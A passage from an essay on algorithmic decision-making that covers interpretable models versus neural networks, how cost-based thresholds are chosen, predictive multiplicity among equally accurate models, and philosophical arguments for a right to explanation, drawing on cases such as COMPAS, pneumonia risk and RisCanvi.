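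Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of these forms contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

### Models a person can follow

With a points table, applicants can work out by hand why they were refused and what would change the decision. The applicant (4, 1, 1) is one point short and could gain it with €10,000 more income, €5,000 less debt or one more year in the job. Any of these changes would also be enough for anyone else who is one point short and has at least €5,000 of debt, which is not true under the network.

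Computers can choose the points from past cases. Rudin gives a five-line table for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It assigns up to two points for earlier arrests, one for arrests under local ordinances, one for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or older. Someone with no points for arrests has a total of 1 at the age of 20, which means a risk of 50%, and a total of −1 at 45, which means a risk of 11.9%. A 20-year-old who is denied parole can see how much age counted and argue that it shouldn't count.

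A short decision tree or list of rules asks a few questions in order. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The program that found this list, CORELS, minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS. We can infer little about neural networks from this, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

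In an additive model, the contribution of each input can follow a curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model has the form

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where β₀ is a constant and each f is one of these curves. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which fit on a two-dimensional map. In one such model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, age contributes −0.27 up to the age of 50, about 0 at 70 and +0.35 at 86. A points table that gave every year the same weight could not represent this.

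### Asthma and pneumonia

That model comes from the best-known case for interpretability, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

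The researchers also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but when asked, they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma paid attention to their breathing and sought help early, and hospitals usually admitted them straight away, often to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that made the risk low.

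The networks' overall accuracy could not have exposed the problem. The researchers measured it on patients left out of the training data, but from the same hospital records, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care. For them, a prediction of low risk was correct. Correcting the model would probably have made its test results slightly worse. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want the uncorrected prediction. The model was wrong only for deciding whom to send home, which the test did not measure.

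The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they did not know what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment. So they chose logistic regression, which had the same fault, but which they could correct by changing the weight for asthma.

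Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairs of inputs to the records of 14,199 of these patients. It showed the asthma pattern again, as well as two similar patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors can delete or redraw the curve for an input after training. According to Caruana, removing asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem, presumably because related inputs such as wheezing can take over its effect. The additive model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

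The rule helped only because someone who knew about asthma read it. Doctors could also have tested a network by changing the asthma entry in some patients' records and seeing how the score changed, but they would first have had to suspect a problem with how the network scored asthma.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Simple models did well in older comparisons. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac (later renamed FICO) reported in 2001 that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. In 2018, FICO held a competition for explaining opaque models of credit default, and according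 to Rudin, interpretable models predicted just as well.

Since then, networks for tabular data have improved a lot. The best ones are now tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A bank gives such a model its past cases and their outcomes along with a new application, and the model predicts the new outcome without further training. The model calculates the score from the records of perhaps thousands of other borrowers as well as the applicant's own, so the score is even harder to explain than an ordinary network's.

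The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 data sets and rates them with Elo points, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win about 91% of its comparisons with the other. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give these ratings from autumn 2026, with all methods except the first tuned to each data set:

| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
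|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees added up) | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

By these ratings, the foundation model should beat the additive model about 98% of the time, though often by a modest amount. If the additive model has an AUC of 0.80, a 21% lower error corresponds to an AUC of about 0.84. EBM's figure in the last column was only 14% in June 2025 and has risen because competing models improved.

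*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) still maintained that very complex networks had made no progress on many problems with noisy outcomes, and could not make any. This now looks wrong as a general claim about tabular data, but it may still be right about a particular bank's data. Cheng and colleagues also report that tuned linear models won 29% of their comparisons on the 98 classification data sets of a second benchmark, BeyondArena.

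How much worse a simpler model does varies widely between data sets. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared a linear model, an additive model, and an additive model that includes pairs of inputs. For predicting diabetes from health data on 70,692 people, their AUCs were 0.825, 0.829 and 0.831, so the linear model did almost as well as the others. For predicting demand for shared bicycles, their typical errors were 142, 100 and 49. The linear model's error was almost three times that of the model with pairs, probably because the inputs interact strongly.

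A bank can't easily tell in advance which kind of data it has. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For yes-or-no outcomes, it found no stable ranking of the methods, and a data set's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best, so the bank has to try several on its own records.

### Why there is often a good simple model

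Rudin also has a theoretical argument, which starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set of good models is

R = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

where f* is the most accurate model and ε is the loss of accuracy that the bank will tolerate. If R is large and varied, one of its members is probably simple.

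*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives two conditions that together guarantee that R contains a simple model. The first is that R contains a complicated model and every model within some distance δ of it. The second is that every complicated model has a simple one within δ of it. The simple model closest to the complicated one must then also be in R. Either condition can fail, because R may be too small or the simple models may be too rigid. For example, no linear points table comes close to a model with strong interactions, although a short tree or an additive model with pairwise terms might.

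Rudin expects R to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the inputs don't determine them. Two borrowers with identical forms may have different outcomes because one falls ill. Such noise narrows the gap in accuracy between models. Suppose that, without it, one model would be right about 99% of borrowers and another about 94%. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the first is right in 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 69.6% of cases and the second in 67.6%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes a less direct effect. With noisy data, complicated models tend to do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those are good.

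This also explains why replacing a network can be easier than imitating it. The loan network always makes the same decision about the same form, so a simple model that imitates its decisions gets no benefit from noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is generally a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in explaining a model already chosen, but not in predicting real, noisy outcomes.

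The argument shows that a good simple model is likely to exist under these conditions, but not how to find one. The search can be hard, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data. A large R is also awkward because equally accurate models may disagree about applicants like (3, 1, 2).

### Where simple models fall short

A single pixel of a photograph means nothing by itself, unlike an input in a loan application, so nobody can write a useful points table for pixels. Short stretches of sound have the same problem, and counting words misses much of what a text means. Complex networks are much more accurate than simpler models in these areas. Rudin proposes building networks with a more readable last step. One of them identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of earlier photographs and adding up the similarities, and it is about as accurate as the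 ordinary network it was built from. People can see which head or wing it matched, but they still cannot follow the network that computes the similarities.

Even an additive model can be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built one to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as the best opaque model's, but it has 4,456 terms. Often fewer than 100 of them matter for a single patient, and doctors can sort these by how much they add to the risk, but a list of 100 terms is still very long for a letter explaining a decision. Koike adds that the curves and maps in such models are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative uses 15 smooth components, but its typical error on the bicycle data was 66, compared with 49 for the less readable model with pairs of features.

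A short table can also hide complexity in its inputs. The bank could calculate h1 and h2 beforehand and print a points table with just one line for each. This would still be the loan network, and an applicant who doesn't know what h2 means would learn nothing from the table.

Small gains in accuracy can affect many people. *TabTune* (2025) estimates that tabular foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than strong methods based on decision trees. For a lender with 500,000 applications a year, a gain of two points would mean 10,000 more correct decisions. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree with Rudin that explanations added afterwards are a poor substitute for an interpretable model. But they think interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine for example, and that lawmakers should face this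 trade-off openly.

Accuracy on a fixed data set can understate the value of a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the engineers could understand the simple models, they found mistakes in the data, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

### If there is an equally accurate simple model, and if there isn't

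Rudin suggests a legal ban on using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

If a points table predicts repayment as well as the bank's network, the bank can't defend the network by its accuracy. It may still want to protect a trade secret, save the cost of developing a new model or prevent applicants from gaming the system. The first two reasons mainly serve the bank, while refused applicants are left not knowing why. Rudin doubts the third, because improving a well-designed credit score should also make someone a better borrower. The case against the network therefore seems strong, at least if the table treats applicants at least as fairly.

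Using the simple model doesn't make its decisions right, though. The three-rule list from Broward County predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even if he has no earlier offences. Such a man can see that the prediction rests on his age and sex, so he has something specific to object to, but a court that relies on the list still has to justify judging him by them.

If the bank says that no simple model is as accurate, it should have to show that it searched seriously for one. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very compact models take much longer to train, so failing to find one in a quick search is weak evidence that none exists. If a serious search fails, the bank gains a reason to use the network and can say how much more accurate it is. It should also say who benefits. Avoiding defaults mainly helps the bank, while reducing mistaken refusals helps people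 who would have repaid. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

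## What justifies the position of the threshold?

A bank that has chosen a model still has to choose a threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer borrowers will default, but the bank will also refuse more people who would have repaid. The bank can use past records to estimate roughly how many mistakes of each kind to expect, but it can't use them alone to decide how many mistaken refusals are worth accepting to avoid one default, because that depends on how bad the two mistakes are.

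### Weighing two mistakes

Suppose a benefits agency has a model whose score p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, so that here a high score counts against the person. The agency can make two mistakes. A false alarm, in which it investigates an honest claimant, has the cost C_FP, and a miss, in which it overlooks a fraud, has the cost C_FN. (FP and FN stand for false positive and false negative.) The costs can include distress as well as money. If the agency flags a claim, the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FP. If it lets the claim pass, the expected cost is p·C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

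(1 − p)·C_FP ≤ p·C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The usual reference for this rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). This simple form assumes that correct decisions have no cost, so only the ratio of the two error costs matters. If a missed fraud counts four times as much as a wrongful investigation, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

If the scores are accurate probabilities, four out of five people who score exactly 0.2 are innocent. The agency investigates all five because it considers four wrongful investigations no worse than one missed fraud. Someone who finds this unacceptable disagrees with the agency about how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed fraud, and improving the model would not settle that disagreement.

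The ratio also depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. A phone call does an honest claimant little harm, but stopping their payments may leave them unable to pay the rent. If wrongly stopping someone's payments is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold for stopping payments is 0.9. A score of 0.3 could then justify a phone call but not stopping the payments.

Choosing a threshold also requires deciding whose costs count. Suppose a bank loses €8,000 when a borrower defaults and earns €2,000 when one repays. Counting only its own money, it should refuse anyone whose probability of default is at least 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2. But a mistaken refusal also harms the applicant. If the bank values that harm at another €2,000, the threshold rises to 4,000 / 12,000, or one third. An applicant to whom the model assigns a default probability of 0.25 would then get the loan instead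 of being refused.

By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.5 treats both mistakes as equally bad. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hiring company pymetrics used this threshold as standard. Its models scored job applicants between 0 and 1 on how they played a set of online games, and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Each model was trained to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics' database, so its score did not estimate how likely an applicant was to do the job well.

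### When does 0.2 mean one in five?

The cost rule needs scores that are real probabilities, so the model must be calibrated. This means that among the people who get any given score, the share who are positive cases equals that score. An agency can check this by grouping past claims by score and comparing the share of frauds in each group with the score. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the data must also be representative and plentiful before anyone applies the rule directly.

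The bank can convert the loan network's score, which isn't a probability, into a probability of default. If 200 of 1,000 past borrowers who scored about 1 defaulted, a score of 1 corresponds to a default probability of 0.2. The bank can do this without understanding the network, but it needs to know what happened to people with that score, and it learns this only about those who got a loan. It has no such records for applicants who scored 0.5, like (4, 1, 1), unless it once used a lower threshold or lends to a few of them as an experiment.

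Calibration is a weak requirement. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no use for distinguishing fraudulent claims from honest ones. A calibrated model can also give the same score to people whose risks differ in ways its inputs don't capture. Cen and colleagues imagine a job applicant whom a model gives a 20% chance of success. The number might reflect the applicant's abilities, or it might be low because the only other chemistry graduate at the company did badly. The applicant would surely want to know which, but can't find out from the fact that the score is calibrated.

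### Thresholds set by capacity

Many organisations base the threshold on their capacity rather than on costs. An agency that receives 10,000 claims and has staff for 1,000 investigations will probably investigate the highest-scoring tenth. The model then only has to rank claims correctly, so calibration doesn't matter. But whether the agency investigates a claimant depends on everyone else's claims. The same claim might be investigated in one month, when it ranks 900th, but not in the next, when it ranks 1,100th.

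A threshold set by capacity still implies a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If the lowest-ranked claim the agency investigates has a fraud probability of 0.05, the agency is acting as if a missed fraud were 19 times as bad as a wrongful investigation. If it believes the ratio is four, it should stop at 0.2 and give some of its investigators other work. If that claim has a probability of 0.5, the agency is ignoring many claims that it considers worth investigating. A shortage of investigators explains the threshold's position but doesn't justify it, because somebody decided how many to employ.

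### How much evidence is enough?

The cost rule is a precise version of an older argument about science, the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

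*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies this to experiments that test whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. With a stricter standard of statistical significance, researchers will mistake fewer harmless doses for harmful ones but overlook more harmful doses. They can reduce both errors only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals. A bank that moves its threshold likewise makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other, and it can reduce both only with a better model.

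Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, and so must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. Jeffrey's division of labour still suits threshold decisions rather well, because engineers can build the model and a minister or a parliament can set the threshold.

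But this doesn't keep all the value judgments in one place. Douglas argues that they also enter earlier, when scientists choose a method or classify unclear data, and that the people who later use the results never see these choices. For example, some models that predict whether released prisoners will reoffend count any new arrest as reoffending, while others count only a new prison sentence. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) notes that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model that predicts arrests can reinforce existing bias. Such a model may still be perfectly calibrated for arrests.

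Deciding whether to rely on predictions at all also carries inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes rather poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude from such results that lives are hard to predict, governments may miss chances to target help better. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may spend public money on forecasts that fail the people they were meant to help.

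### Defending the threshold in public

An agency can defend its threshold publicly even if nobody understands its network. It can announce that it treats a missed fraud as four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, and publish how many honest people it investigates each year as a result. Claimants, journalists and members of parliament can dispute the ratio without understanding the network. Rudner wanted scientists to be this open about their value judgments because he thought they would otherwise make those judgments haphazardly.

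This only partly answers a claimant who scored 0.3 and asks why the agency is investigating them. The agency can explain why it investigates everyone who scores at least 0.2, but not why this claim scored 0.3 instead of 0.1. Likewise, the applicant (4, 1, 1) might accept that 1 is a sensible threshold and still want to know why their score was 0.5.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

For people close to the threshold, the score may depend on accidents of training. If training had given h2 the weight −1 instead of −1.5, the applicant (4, 1, 1) would have scored 2 − 1 = 1, and the bank would have approved the loan. Of the 72 possible applicants on whom we compared the network with the points table, this change reverses the decision for four: (2, 0, 0), (4, 1, 1), (5, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 2). The original network refuses each of them by one point or less, and the altered one approves them.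 If two of the four would repay and two would default, the networks are equally accurate on these 72 applicants.

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models that are about equally accurate overall make different decisions about some individuals. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes the issue as whether a prediction "could have been different under an equally valid model", not whether it is correct. The same paper cites a finding that two networks trained from different random starts disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. A bank whose network misjudges 20% of borrowers should then expect retraining from a different random start to change the decision for roughly 20% of borrowers, including some the first network judged correctly.

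Disagreement can be less common than that. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They used the records of prisoners released up to 2018 to build 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then tested the tables on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 tables made the same prediction for about 70% of these people. On average, two tables picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of them.

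This is much more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, r·(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is highest when the errors are spread evenly over everybody, and for a large set of models with an average error rate e, the chance that two of them agree can then be as low as about

1 − 2e(1 − e)

If 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people and their mistakes were independent, any two would agree on about 54% of people. The models in Catalonia agreed far more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people, even though they gave the inputs very different weights. Singh and Castillo suspect that agreement was also higher because of their extra requirements, such as the rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a prisoner's risk score. Earlier studies without such requirements often found more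 disagreement.

Nearly all the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern, with members of minority groups affected more than others. The Catalan result also shows that arbitrariness isn't limited to neural networks, since a person could work through any of the 78 tables by hand. A prisoner can know exactly which points led to a high-risk label and still have no explanation for why the prison uses this table rather than one of the other 77.

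### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas have called this a "crisis of justifiability". They argue that a bank can't defend refusing a loan by citing its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved it.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, disagree. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they conclude that calling a lender's method arbitrary is best understood as the complaint that it serves the lender's own aims less well than it could. A bank with such a method loses money, but it has no duty to its applicants to be good at making money. They therefore think that one arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. A refusal can wrong an applicant if, for example, the bank promised to use certain criteria or its method discriminates by race, but then the wrong lies in the broken promise or the discrimination.

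The applicant (4, 1, 1) has a slightly different complaint. Both versions of the network serve the bank equally well, so the bank has no reason to prefer the one that refuses this applicant. Creel and Hellman's argument seems to cover this too. If the bank doesn't owe applicants the best available method, it hardly owes them a reason for choosing between two equally good ones. The argument is less convincing for a benefits agency, which is supposed to act for the public, including its claimants. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where people have other rights that make accuracy a duty.

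They do see a moral problem when many institutions use the same model. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified for a job. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and an equally good one identifies all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan can't find work anywhere. Exclusion on this scale does so much harm that it needs a justification, and there is none if the rule is arbitrary. Even a rule that helps employers might not help them enough to justify the harm. Breaking up monopolies may not solve the problem, because companies that train their models on the same data tend to reject the same people.

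Bommasani and colleagues obtained the results of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all scored by pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, roughly the average, this would happen to about one applicant in 6,000. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and applicants were rejected by every company about as often as chance predicts.

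These figures don't show that the rejections were arbitrary, since some people may really be less suited to the jobs they apply for. And when Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the models score each of 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared model needn't exclude more people than separate models would. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one model or 90. If there are three candidates and two employers, and the rankings are random as far as anyone knows, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job whether or not the employers share a model. A shared model seems to exclude more people only if we imagine that employers hire everybody who scores above a fixed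 threshold, in which case using different models would create additional jobs.

This is a good reply about hiring, but lending is different because a bank often lends to everyone above its threshold. Suppose one bank uses the weight −1.5. The applicant (4, 1, 1) can still get a loan if a second bank uses −1, but if both use −1.5, the applicant gets no loan and nobody else gets it instead. So Creel and Hellman's worry is more serious for lending. But variety has a drawback in lending too, because applicants can keep trying banks until they find one whose model scores them too high, and banks that notice this will raise their thresholds.

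### What to do with people near the threshold

One proposal is to let the model abstain. The bank would train several equally accurate networks, decide a case automatically when they agree, and set it aside when they don't. The main objection is that somebody still has to decide the cases set aside. In Catalonia, these would have been 30% of the total if the prisons had required all 78 models to agree.

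The obvious candidate is a human reviewer. The 357 lay people surveyed in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) preferred human decision-makers both to a random choice between models and to the arbitrary use of one model. The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), which built two similarly accurate models to score 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The models put more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random, and a more favourable score made hardly any difference to whether the applicant got in.

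The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the scores only as a rough guide, never as a threshold. The experiment shows that careful reviewers can keep a model's arbitrariness out of their decisions, perhaps by largely ignoring the model. It doesn't show that their own decisions were less arbitrary. Lee and colleagues also cite less encouraging cases, such as that of judges in Kentucky, who overrode recommendations based on risk scores more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

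Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models assigns, on the legal principle that doubts should count in favour of the accused. Compared with a typical single points table, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders wrongly classed as unlikely to reoffend from 17% to 31%. The average of the two error rates hardly changed, so the policy works much like a more lenient threshold and needs the same kind of defence. Singh and Castillo argue that an overestimated risk harms the prisoner, who is in a poor position to contest it, though they admit that their policy reduces public safety. The outcome also depends on how many models are built, because adding a model to the set can lower people's scores but never raise them.

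The most controversial proposal is a lottery. Creel and Hellman suggest that employers and lenders pick one of the equally good models at random for each decision, so that neither Juan nor Alice is shut out everywhere. A lottery could also provide variety where competition can't. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) gives the example of immigration, where a country has only one authority. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) bases the case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that when several people have a claim to something only some can have, giving each a chance respects the claims of those who go without.

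Hedden and Raghavan reply that candidates' claims are usually unequal, and that fairness may just require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if fairness did require unequal chances, a lottery could be less fair than no lottery. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first the job outright comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin would.

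This objection is weakest near the threshold, where equally good models disagree about who has the stronger claim. But a lottery restricted to such cases needs a rule about who takes part, which creates two new thresholds, and it gives more draws to applicants who can apply many times. The people in the survey also disliked random choices between models. A lottery would still be easier to explain than the present system in one respect, because the bank could truthfully tell the applicant (4, 1, 1) that its models disagreed and that the draw selected one that rejects the application. That explanation would leave out why the models scored the application as they did.

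## Why would an ethical justification require an explanation?

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex and secret model for identifying bad teachers, and the city used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, reports that Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher and one of their colleagues, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they were unable to explain. We can turn the thought behind this question into an argument:

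1. If a decision has serious consequences for someone, the decision-maker must be able to justify it to that person.
2. Such a justification must cite the considerations on which the decision rests.
3. If the decision came from comparing a neural network's score with a threshold, nobody can state these considerations.
4. So nobody can justify the decision to that person.

The third premise is too strong as a general claim. A bank that uses a network can still give a short, true reason for refusing someone with an income of €40,000 and a debt of €50,000. But if the premise holds for a large network and an applicant close to the threshold, the argument depends on its first two premises, which are moral claims. Philosophers have defended them on several grounds, which call for different kinds of explanation.

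### Causes and reasons

The considerations a decision rests on can be the facts that produced it or the facts that support it. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because of the applicant's accent and later notices that the applicant's debts are high. The debts may be a good reason to refuse the loan, but they are not why the officer refused it. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, calls an account that only shows why an act was permissible a "mere justification". The second premise requires a justifying explanation, which also shows how and why the act came about.

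Mere justifications are easy to produce. The bank could let its network decide and have an employee search each refused application for something that counts against it. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), the employee would probably cite a debt of a quarter of the income. But the applicant (4, 1, 3) has the same income and debt and gets the loan, so the debt alone can't show that the refusal was right. The employee could also give the same reason if the network had refused the applicant on disgraceful grounds.

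Vredenburgh distinguishes motives from other causes. If illness keeps Aruna from collecting her friend Myisha from the airport, the illness is a cause but not a motive. The loan network has no motives, so an explanation of its refusals can't cite any. Motives and reasons belong to the people who use the network, and Müller thinks explainable AI currently aims to enable these people to explain the decisions they base on the network's output.

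### A method or a single decision

It also matters whether the bank has to justify its method or a single refusal. Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for the use of a model as a whole. Experts have to show that the model is reliable and fair, and the burden of proof is on the organisation. Someone who contests a single decision, however, usually has to find the mistake in it themselves.

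An organisation may be able to justify its method even when it is wrong about a particular person. The benefits agency with a threshold of 0.2 can tell everyone it investigates why it uses that threshold, including the honest people it wrongly suspected.

A person who asks "why?" may want an explanation of the individual decision, of the rule behind it, or of the institution's conduct in adopting it. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a company's deep learning program rejects. Nora may ask which of her characteristics caused the rejection. She may also ask which facts about her the company recorded, whose data the program learned from, and what its designers meant by a good employee. If staff turnover is expensive, they may have meant someone who stays a long time. Nora can object to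 that definition even if nobody knows how the network arrived at her score.

### Finding wrongful grounds

An explanation could reveal that a decision rests on something that should have played no part in it. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's imagined lawsuit, a bank's algorithm never receives an applicant's race, but the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. A separate panel of human judges rates ten real applicants as equally qualified, but the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

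In this example, people discover the discrimination without any explanation of the network. If five of the ten applicants were white and the algorithm had picked five people at random, the chance of it picking exactly the white ones would have been 1 in 252. It may be nearly impossible to find out how and why the network discriminates, but a regulator who only has to decide whether to stop the bank may not need to know. Statistics are also safer than SHAP and LIME for this purpose, since a bank can manipulate those methods to hide discrimination.

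Statistics on refusal rates are less useful to a single applicant. Suppose a bank refuses 60% of black applicants and 40% of equally qualified white ones. Of every 60 black applicants it refuses, about 20 would have got the loan if the bank had treated black and white applicants alike, but the statistics don't show which 20. Someone could change the entries on one applicant's form that stand in for race and run the network again, but they would first have to know which entries those are.

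An audit also tests only for wrongs that somebody has thought of. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a person whom every bank in the world refuses despite a seemingly excellent application, possibly because their first name is common among people who don't pay their debts. Regulators don't normally compare approval rates by first name, and too few people may have that name for a difference to show up.

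Statistics can help determine when an explanation is required. According to Vredenburgh, American employment law treats selecting members of one group at less than about 80% of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of discrimination. If the most successful group's rate is 50%, for example, a rate below 40% for another group is suspicious. Only employers with suspicious results have to justify their method, which requires explaining the rule they used.

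### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh's own argument covers fair decisions as well as unfair ones. It starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He never learns the court's rules, so he can't follow them or appeal, and he is eventually executed. Vredenburgh says he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the abilities to influence the rules, to plan one's life to meet them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

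Vredenburgh argues from this interest to a right using T. M. Scanlon's account, in which rights limit the discretion of people with power. A proposed limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh thinks a right to explanation meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods important for justice.

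The right is to general information, rather than to the history of a particular decision. To influence a rule, people need to know what it is and the main reasons for it. For example, when an American regulator asked the public in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rules, few people could have usefully answered the bare question of whether internet providers should treat all data equally. People need the same information to complain that an official has misapplied a rule. To plan, they need to know the rule and something about cause and effect, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay.

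Under Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, people could correct mistakes caused by income averaging once they knew about that rule, without an individual explanation of their debt notices. The government wanted to find people who had earned too much in some fortnight to be entitled to their benefits, but its program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the program counted A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the worker had no income. The government could therefore demand money that the worker did not owe.

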